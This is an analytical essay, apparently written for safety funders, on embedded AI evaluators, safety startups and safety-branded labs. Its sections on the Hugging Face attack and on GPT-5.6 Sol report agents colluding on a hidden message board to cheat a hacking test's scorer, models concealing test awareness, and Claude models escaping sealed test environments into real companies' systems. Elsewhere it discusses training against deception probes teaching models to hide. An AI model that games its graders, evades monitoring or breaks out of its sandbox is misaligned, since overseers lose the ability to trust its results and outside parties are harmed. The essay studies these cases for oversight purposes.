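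She should also publish her reasons and what would make her leave. Carlsmith did this in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He wrote that he would treat losing the freedom to write publicly as a strong reason to leave. He also said that the technology had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any company build superintelligence yet. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) asks researchers to say something very similar. Trying to say this publicly would also show her how freely she can speak in her new job.

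The shares are harder to justify. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking equity, since he might have to conclude that further training was unsafe, and that conclusion would lose him money. Carlsmith had written that he would arrange his finances so he could afford to leave or see the shares fall, but acknowledged some risk of bias remained. The researcher could ask for cash instead, or commit the shares to charity before she starts.

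| Version of the offer | Forecast | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| As described | Slightly better than her current job, or equal after the discount | Accept only with a policy she would want others to follow, published reasons and no personal stake in the shares |
| The work mainly improves products and speeds up AI five times as much | Refuse: net effect of −0.002 | Refuse |
| The lab forbids her to criticise it after she leaves | May still accept, if she expects enough influence | Refuse |
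| The work is honest and harmless but achieves nothing | Refuse: she gives up useful outside work | Nothing forbids it |

The two methods give different answers about the gag clause because silence is just one more drawback in the forecast, and a large enough hope of influence can outweigh it. They also differ on the useless job because the rules are mostly about what to avoid. The researcher could use the rules to decide which terms are unacceptable, then use the forecast to choose among the remaining jobs.

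Carlsmith considered both kinds of argument. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, but was less sure than he would have liked. He also thought it can be right to work for a harmful institution if one's own work there does good. One reader said his post read as a full justification for not taking the job. Another answered that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently. The argument wasn't settled, but because he published his reasons, both readers have something specific to check later, including whether he still writes freely about AI.

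## Evaluation organizations that work inside labs

Safety researchers can now see inside a lab without taking its salary and shares. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators, who can examine unreleased models and question the people building them. The safety community funds and staffs much of this work. Like Open Philanthropy in 2017, the community hopes that being close to a lab will bring influence, and it gives the lab some approval in return.

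### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

METR studies what AI systems can do without human help, and especially whether they could speed up AI research. It also reviews labs' reports on the risks of their own models. It takes no payment for assessing risk, but Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others give it free use of their models. In one investigation at OpenAI, METR used about $400,000 of computing at list prices, and OpenAI bore the cost. METR raises its budget elsewhere, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months.

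Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they didn't intend. It started on philanthropic grants. It now also offers monitoring software called Watcher, which gives it a kind of commercial interest METR doesn't have.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so labs can't threaten its budget. It tests frontier models, often before release, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But no British law obliges labs to hand over an unreleased model, so the institute too depends on their cooperation.

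Nobody has settled how to pay for a much larger version of this work, though the labs are the obvious customers. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says evaluators need a viable business model.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this isn't enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before the public sees it. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can judge by questioning the model. And a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour.

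OpenAI attributes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face mainly to a prototype it never intended to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered the model.

On 12 September Dario Amodei promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Later that month both companies signed a White House document along with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the document includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

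Anthropic acted first, giving six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems in October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic appears to have made concessions in the talks.

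Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs permission to publish its review of one chapter of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic also works with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes the criterion that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has an obvious reason to keep a business partner happy.

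OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organizations. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The other two are Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

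Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Each agreement covers chosen questions and gives evaluators the access OpenAI thinks they need to answer them, whereas an employee can follow up something odd in another part of the company. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. Mowshowitz hopes this first phase will lead to something closer to what Altman promised.

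| Arrangement in 2026 | What the evaluators could see | Who could hold back findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR tests GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the published summary |
| METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack, August | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week, and some staff | OpenAI could redact |
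| METR works inside Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio reviews part of Anthropic's risk report | Material for the chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo works inside OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

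Apollo also agreed not to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

The condition matters more because of a dispute in October, when OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI denied. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, CNBC reported. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who believe Balesni will probably tell evaluators less, even if the contracts allow them to share more.

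### What outside access has revealed

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best evidence so far of what outsiders can find. METR carried it out with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. They published 91 pages on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report (Fortune, 2026). Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices (extract republished by beSpacific, 2026). They read, or had AI systems read, transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

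*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents taking a hacking test in separate environments used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. They quickly found a general way to cheat, then worried that the scoring program would reject answers obtained that way. They spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

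This is useful because an agent that only pursues a high score needs different remedies from one that is trying to escape human control. OpenAI could have reached the same conclusion alone, but fewer people would have believed it, because the company stood to benefit from the less frightening explanation.

OpenAI also limited what the investigators could ask. They had to concentrate on the week of 7 to 13 July, although agents had used such message boards in training since May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after the 13th. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's plans to fix it. The investigators couldn't run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. To read so many transcripts in so little time, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had accounted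 for roughly 5 percent of the activity. In at least one case, an AI system's analysis didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive.

One critic argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent. That's a fair description of the terms, though OpenAI invited the team back twice when the first set of data was too limited. The report provides strong evidence about how the agents behaved that week, but very little about whether OpenAI is now safe.

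Outside access has also produced more general warnings. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR published this in May, and seven weeks later agents at OpenAI were organising an attack that staff had not understood. The warning was good, but it didn't lead to adequate safeguards in time.

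In November, after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump. The unreleased models rule that out. Even a well-informed outsider, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

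METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. After reading the November findings, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. This matters because some of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply to a model that is helping to double the pace of progress. METR can't make Anthropic act on its policy, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded by promising to explain publicly where the company stands in relation to it.

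The clearest benefits may come from less dramatic work. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October employees of METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Labs usually want to fix such weaknesses, and can do so without public pressure.

### Criticism from someone who wants to come back

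A lab can influence an evaluator's reports without censoring them, because it can decline to invite back an evaluator whose report it dislikes. An evaluator who knows this may soften a sentence or leave a question unasked, and nobody outside would notice.

METR's record counts against the worst version of this fear. It published an awkward finding about Anthropic while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

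Anyone who tracks how their work might speed up AI development should take that reason seriously, but it also applies to nearly everything a lab might prefer to hide. METR partly addressed this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where they have to take METR's word.

### When a test reassures people too much

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a published assessment may establish little. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

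METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

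METR also called it "a reassuring sign" that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's cheating and concealment, since this suggested OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. METR added that it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to hide them. This is sensible, but it makes such test results very hard to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* sets METR's reassurance beside Apollo's finding that the model mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The model may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have stopped writing down that it recognised them.

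METR published its summary on 26 June and listed OpenAI's extensive internal monitoring among the good signs. By then, agents had been using unauthorised message boards for weeks, and the attack on Hugging Face was less than a month away. METR had tested one model through a remote connection, so it had little chance of discovering the agents' use of the boards, but a reader reassured by its remarks about monitoring would still have been wrong.

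METR acknowledged the limits of its authority in a footnote. It explained that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that nobody should treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It also said that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions or tone. But most people who hear that a respected nonprofit tested a model before release will not read the footnote.

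### Tests as targets

A test can also become a target for developers. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, up from around 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying.

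Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that this was a mistake. Epoch's contract had stopped it from naming OpenAI until around the o3 announcement, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some back to check.

The public version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the public model differed from the one in the announcement, OpenAI may have used much more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. But Epoch's silence left people with no good way to settle whether OpenAI had cheated when it mattered. Publication rights should therefore include the right to say from the first day who paid.

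A lab can benefit from a test without copying any answers, because engineers can use a hard test with reliable scoring to learn which changes improve a model. Developers can also adjust models to pass safety tests. If a lab keeps adjusting a model until an evaluator stops finding deception, it may have trained the model to be honest or to deceive more skilfully.

### Damage caused by testing

To learn whether a model can do something dangerous, evaluators have to let it try. OpenAI says its models were operating under reduced safeguards in the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the July attack. METR and Redwood Research estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs in that test couldn't be broken into in the intended way. The test therefore gave very capable agents many impossible hacking tasks, which is likely to encourage cheating.

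Outside testers can also make mistakes like this. In 2026 Irregular, a security contractor, ran tests in which Claude models reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed, then got into the systems of real companies that hadn't agreed to be part of the tests. METR is investigating the incidents, according to Tom's Guide.

Evaluators also hold secrets that other people want. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The danger will grow as evaluators receive more access, so a funder should be willing to pay for secure computers and someone to monitor them.

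### How the bet compares with a board seat

An embedded evaluator has to notice a problem and then either persuade the lab to fix it or tell others about it. Suppose the evaluator has an 80 percent chance of noticing, and the lab fixes one problem in four after a private conversation. If the lab doesn't fix the problem, there is a 70 percent chance that the evaluator can publish enough detail, and publication has a 20 percent chance of changing what the lab does. The evaluator's total chance of changing what the lab does is then 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.7 × 0.2), or about 28 percent. The chance was 24 percent for the director whose managers sometimes listen.

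The improvements will usually be smaller, since repairing a monitoring system does less to reduce risk than changing a lab's strategy. If each removes 0.2 points of risk, the expected benefit is about 0.057 points. A quarter of a month of acceleration, at 0.04 points a month, adds back 0.01. False reassurance could easily add more. If there is a 5 percent chance that a favourable report leads a government or a board to skip a safeguard worth 0.5 points, that adds 0.025, leaving a net benefit of about 0.02. The bet becomes harmful once that chance passes about 9 percent. These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones, but they give a funder some reason to worry more about how people will use an evaluator's name than about acceleration.

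These organizations still accelerate AI development to some degree. Goodfire will help OpenAI debug its training runs, which may make the models better as well as safer. Better monitoring lets a lab trust its agents with more work. News that Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before could make its rivals hurry.

Evaluation organizations that work inside labs share several weaknesses with the OpenAI board seat. The lab chooses the evaluator, so it can again avoid difficult critics. The evaluator gets much of its information from staff who may be afraid to talk, and it can't force anyone to act. Expectations of influence should therefore be lowered here too, especially where the lab can approve the report.

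An evaluator can publish its findings while it still has access to a lab. METR has published dated reports that anyone can compare with later events, whereas Holden Karnofsky left almost no public record of what he achieved on OpenAI's board. METR owes the company no legal duty, and it brings no grant like the $30 million Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI. It can also stop working with a lab and still be useful, because it can evaluate other labs and explain why it left.

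When an evaluator leaves a lab, its earlier approval stays on the record, it can't reveal the secrets it learned, and the lab may replace it with a firm that asks fewer questions. Even so, a four-month agreement that ends with a published report is far easier to reverse than helping to found a company.

OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release but appears to have no staff of its own. An evaluator who reported directly to the committee could tell it about a problem before managers decided how to present it, and the committee could protect the evaluator's access. Funders could reasonably make this arrangement a condition of paying for the work.

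### What would make evaluators more independent

Financial conflicts of interest are the easiest part to fix. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the labs they assess, a rule that would raise questions about Accenture's role. Philanthropists can fund evaluators in place of the labs, although many of the largest new donors will hold Anthropic shares. Labs could also pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the evaluators, so the labs couldn't pick lenient ones.

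For publication, METR has proposed private interviews with staff, prompt release of assessments and openness about limits on access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the developer and report publicly on each. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will examine the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. A verdict on a single claim is harder to present as general approval, and readers can easily see when an evaluator couldn't reach one.

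METR also wants labs to keep systematic records of incidents and allow deeper investigations of the most serious ones, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder. A lab that agreed to this before an incident couldn't choose the dates and questions afterwards, as OpenAI did in August.

None of these measures stops a lab from ending an arrangement it dislikes, and preventing that would probably take a law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to say how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require them to let evaluators in. Anthropic backed SB 53, as well as New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and SB 315 in Illinois. The Decoder describes all three as transparency bills and reports that Amodei no longer thinks they are enough. He wants compulsory testing by qualified third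 parties for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency that can block dangerous models.

An evaluator with a legal right of entry could write a harsh report and still return the following year. But the law would not improve the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about behaviour outside the test, and Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that assessing several AI agents together is "a mess". If a government required models to pass today's tests before release, a model that passed would have official approval that the science can't yet support. Legislators could start by guaranteeing access and publication, and add a pass mark only when evaluators can show that their tests predict what models do in use.

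## Startups that sell safety

Some safety supporters back safety-branded startups, which can pay for more safety work by selling tools that inspect, test or monitor AI.

### Why some funders want safety companies to make money

Startups can raise money that philanthropists don't have. FAR AI, a safety nonprofit, needed several funders to reach a little over $30 million in commitments for all of 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). In August 2026, Zenity, which sells software for policing AI agents, announced a single round of $125 million (Gordon, *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million Norwest-led round*, 2026). Most of Zenity's investors would probably not have given that money to a charity.

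Customers also find faults that grantmakers may miss. A company that relies on a tool every day soon notices when it fails, while a grantmaker mostly sees papers and progress reports and may keep funding a method that works only in the laboratory. But customers can report only the failures they notice, so they won't report that a tool missed a model that was successfully hiding its aims.

The third argument is that a safety method does nothing until a lab uses it, and a lab may find it easier to buy a working product than to rebuild one from a paper. In its own press release, Alice (2026), a company that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, claims to work with eight of the ten leading developers, including Anthropic and Google, and to have yearly revenue of close to $100 million. Few nonprofits could claim similar figures.

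If investors are this willing, a safety-minded backer's influence and approval probably matter more than the money, as with the early labs.

### How a safety product can speed up AI

Most customers want AI that makes fewer mistakes, and such AI can also do more. An agent that must complete 20 steps without a mistake, and gets each one wrong 5 percent of the time, finishes about 36 percent of its tasks. A tool that halves the error rate raises that to about 60 percent. The seller can truthfully call this a safety improvement, and it also makes the agent much more useful to the customer.

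Investors add to the problem because they want growth. A startup might earn $10 million a year from monitoring software and $10 million from tools that improve training. If monitoring revenue grows by 20 percent a year and revenue from the training tools doubles each year, monitoring will fall from half of the startup's revenue to 18 percent in three years, even if nobody decides to abandon safety.

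Staff and methods can move too. A developer who feeds an evaluation's score back into training turns the evaluation into a reinforcement learning environment, in which a model is trained to improve its score. Labs will therefore pay a lot for people who are good at building evaluations.

### Goodfire and training on interpretability

Goodfire sells interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic joined Goodfire's $50 million round in 2025, according to the company's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026, Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion from B Capital, Eric Schmidt and others (Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists them all).

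The company and the biotechnology firm Prima Mente examined a model trained on biological data and identified a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. The company has also used interpretability to train a language model, and says this halved the model's hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact.

Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, explains the approach in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. If a model trains on maths problems answered in pirate slang, it gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire wants to keep the maths and drop the slang. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, each of which researchers can try to label in words. It then estimates how strongly a training example acts on each feature:

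*effect on a feature = average over the text of (how active the feature is × overlap between the feature's direction and the gradient)*

The gradient is the direction of change that would reduce the model's error on that example. Deleting the pirate part of the gradient doesn't work, because the model still learns the slang another way. McGrath says other algorithms avoid this by working with the training process instead of against it.

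To reduce hallucinations, Goodfire used a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity. The probe ran on a frozen copy of the model, and its outputs were used as rewards for the model being trained. Since training couldn't alter the frozen copy, the model couldn't earn rewards just by changing its own internals. McGrath reports that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

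Goodfire uses its interpretability methods to train models, and some safety researchers think this could make the methods useless for inspecting models. The worry is common enough that the practice has a nickname, "the most forbidden technique". As *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* describes the problem, developers penalise the bad thoughts they detect, and the model learns to have the same thoughts where the detector can't find them.

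Training models against a test for deception can make them more honest on average and still let more deceptive ones pass. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of models are deceptive and the test catches 90 percent of those. Then 1 percent of all models are deceptive and pass. Now suppose training against the test halves the number of deceptive models, but the test then catches only 30 percent of them. Deceptive models that pass rise to 3.5 percent of the total, more than three times as many as before. To avoid any increase, the test would have to keep catching at least 80 percent of deceptive models.

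McGrath acknowledges this tension. He suggests using lightweight interpretability tools in training and different, more resource-intensive ones for testing, though he concedes that tools resting on the same assumptions may fail together. *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* defends the research because nobody yet knows how easily such tools break. Its author, an interpretability researcher, worries more about developers who repeatedly retrain the probe during training, and doubts that interpretability is reliable enough to serve as a final test anyway. He or she also expects labs to find these methods too awkward to adopt soon. One commenter replied that adding a probe would take a few days at most. Another feared that labs would use any method that seemed to stop cheating unless someone first proved that it hid the problem. That would leave the method's doubters to supply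 the evidence, and a company with a product to sell has little reason to wait for it.

### Who Goodfire's customers are

The forum user themanxloiner asked in *themanxloiner's shortform* whether Goodfire's new funding was a big deal, which led to a debate between McGrath and a critic about the business. McGrath had promised that Goodfire wouldn't work on self-improving superintelligence. The critic asked how Goodfire could then sell to the leading labs, which had said they were building it.

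McGrath answered that labs were "terrible customers". He said they were few enough to dictate terms and could build the technology themselves, and that Goodfire could hardly sell it to them without revealing how it worked. He would endorse using it in a frontier training run only if there were a strong solution to the testing problem. But he wouldn't rule out labs as customers, because Goodfire might want to sell them harmless monitoring tools, and a really good alignment method would be worthless if no lab used it. He admitted he hadn't worked out how such a method would reach them.

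The critic couldn't see where else investors expected to get more than a billion dollars of profit, and thought a lab would most likely buy the company. He also said that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. McGrath called the concern fair and said the standard paperwork no longer included such terms, but declined to give further details.

Goodfire later agreed to work inside OpenAI, but that doesn't make OpenAI a main customer, so McGrath may still be right. OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire, however, supports the critic's guess about a sale. At the reported price of more than $5 billion, investors in the February round would have made about four times their money within a year. Goodfire's public purpose wouldn't oblige it to refuse such an offer.

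Goodfire now also sells Silico, a platform for training and debugging models, for $1,000 a month per user, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Goodfire's custom research projects can cost more than $1 million. Its *Understand and debug your AI model* advertises changes that "improve performance" and a materials project that produced about 30 percent more viable candidates. The selling point is better models. Many of the customers build specialised scientific models, which few people fear, but the same platform works on language models.

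### Conjecture's attempt to keep investors out of control

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in 2022 as a for-profit alignment research company. Most of its early staff came from EleutherAI. Conjecture had raised $25 million by the end of that year, according to Longterm Wiki, and its backers included the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, and Sam Bankman-Fried.

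Conjecture's founders expected investors to push for profit. They kept full control of the board and a supermajority of the votes, and told investors they meant to keep both indefinitely if they could. They also said the company would study state-of-the-art models without advancing the frontier.

Investors can't overrule founders who keep voting control, but a company spending its investors' money must eventually sell something or raise more, and new investors can ask for new terms. Critics on an effective altruism forum argued that Conjecture had grown too fast, before it had promising results, and had no clear plan for balancing profit against safety. By March 2026, Conjecture was inviting visitors to its website to request a demonstration and promising a new AI architecture that would make advanced AI controllable. If the architecture works, companies will want it even if they have never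 thought about extinction.

Leahy stopped running Conjecture in 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. Safety supporters usually worry about staff leaving for capabilities work, but he left for advocacy. There is little sign that Conjecture sped up AI much. The greater harm may have been the loss of several years of its researchers' time.

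### Mechanize and the people who left Epoch

Mechanize sells capabilities, not safety, but its founders came from Epoch AI, which safety donors had supported. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch in April 2025 to start the company. It builds reinforcement learning environments that imitate office and software work, and sells them to leading labs. Teal's job advertisement *Senior Software Engineer* gives the company's goal as "the full automation of the economy".

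Mechanize first raised $9.1 million, according to Signalbase's *Mechanize raises $9.1M seed round*. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* lists further funding in April 2026 at a valuation of $500 million. Rocketlist's *Mechanize, Inc* lists Friedman, Gross and Patrick Collison among the company's investors. All three had also backed Conjecture, so they evidently didn't require a startup to share Conjecture's worries.

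*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that the launch drew a lot of anger online. Besiroglu replied that automation would make people richer even if AI took every job, and he estimated the market at $60 trillion a year, roughly what the world pays in wages, according to dev.ua. He later said the company was focusing on white-collar work.

Safety supporters complained that former staff of a safety organization were now speeding up AI. Defenders answered that Epoch studied AI trends and had never been committed to safety in the sense critics meant, and that the founders had openly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk for years. If so, the founders were acting on views that funders could have asked about, and money hadn't corrupted them. Epoch's director said he too had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more, though he stressed that his staff held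 a range of views.

One participant asked whether an organization should return unspent donations if its outlook changes. In early 2023, Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025, long enough for opinions to shift. The participant conceded that donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for. A funder who pays in stages could avoid this dispute by asking about the organization's views before each payment.

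An investor in Mechanize said he worried more about labs trying to build "geniuses in a data center" than about AI that does ordinary jobs. Someone pointed out that better training environments help build both.

Other companies would meet much of the demand if Mechanize closed. Fortune (2026) reported that Mechanize's competitor Deeptune raised $43 million in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz. According to Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, another competitor, Fleet, was in talks at a valuation of about $750 million. This competition makes Mechanize's net acceleration of AI smaller than its sales suggest, although each of these companies could use the same excuse.

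### Resolution's $160 million without investors

Resolution, formerly called Sequent, also raised startup-sized funding in 2026, but it is a nonprofit. Its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving, the only funder so far, called this the funder's biggest grant yet for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The full $160 million is more than five times the 2017 grant to OpenAI.

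Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus founded the startup Resolution, according to Built In's *Resolution*. Its leaders include Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind. Resolution wants to use AI to speed up mathematical theory and careful experiments on alignment, and has ruled out large training runs. It will publish any evidence it finds that alignment is hard, though such evidence would be awkward for a company selling a solution.

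Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that Resolution had few results to show in its first months, but had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff. Resolution hopes to raise perhaps ten times as much money and work more closely with frontier companies. Tools that automate alignment research could help labs automate other research, so it should keep an acceleration ledger too.

The grant weakens the argument that only investors can pay for ambitious safety work. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. But a nonprofit with one funder has nobody else to turn to for money, and tying $52 million partly to hiring creates some of the same pressure to grow that investors would.

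### Four questions for a safety startup

| | Goodfire | Conjecture | Mechanize | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who would buy this if no one cared about catastrophe? | Companies that want better models | Companies that want software they can control | Its present customers, the labs | Nobody, since it sells nothing |
| What does it speed up? | Training and debugging | Probably little so far | Agents that do office and software work | Automated research, if its tools spread |
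| What may its backers force? | A sale to a lab | Little by vote, but it needs revenue | More sales to labs | Faster hiring |
| What remains if support ends? | Methods, and software that a buyer could own | Research and trained staff | Environments already sold and models trained in them | Published theory and trained staff |

If customers would stop paying for a product once a danger went away, the product's value depends on reducing that danger. Alice and Zenity come close to passing this test, because a company whose agents never misbehaved would have no use for either. Goodfire's monitoring tools may pass it, but its training tools don't. Mechanize's environments would sell just as well if AI were perfectly safe.

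Even Alice's customers are mostly paying to avoid leaks, fraud and misuse that would hurt them directly. A tool that lowers the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by one in a million is worth $100 million to the world, but a customer with $1 billion to lose should pay at most $1,000 for it. The market will therefore supply protection against ordinary failures and very little against catastrophe, however responsible the sellers are.

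Philanthropists can pay for safety tests that customers won't buy. Goodfire's customers have good reason to buy cheap tools that improve training, but much less reason to buy the slow, expensive tests that McGrath wants to keep separate from training. A funder could commission those tests under a separate contract, on the condition that neither Goodfire nor any company that later buys it uses the tests in training.

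## New labs founded in the name of safety

A safety startup that depends on customers tends to build what they will pay for. In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which planned to have no customers until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field.

Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, citing a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI concentrated on products and revenue after ChatGPT's success, which left Sutskever's team with fewer resources for studying the dangers of advanced AI. Levy had also worked at OpenAI, and Gross had invested in Conjecture.

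### From no products to a first model

Safe Superintelligence promises "one goal and one product" on its website. It plans to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". Its founders call this a "straight shot" because they meant to skip the chatbots and business software that other labs sell along the way. They expected this to protect their work from short-term commercial pressure.

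Investors paid a great deal for a company with nothing to sell.

| Date | Money raised | Reported valuation |
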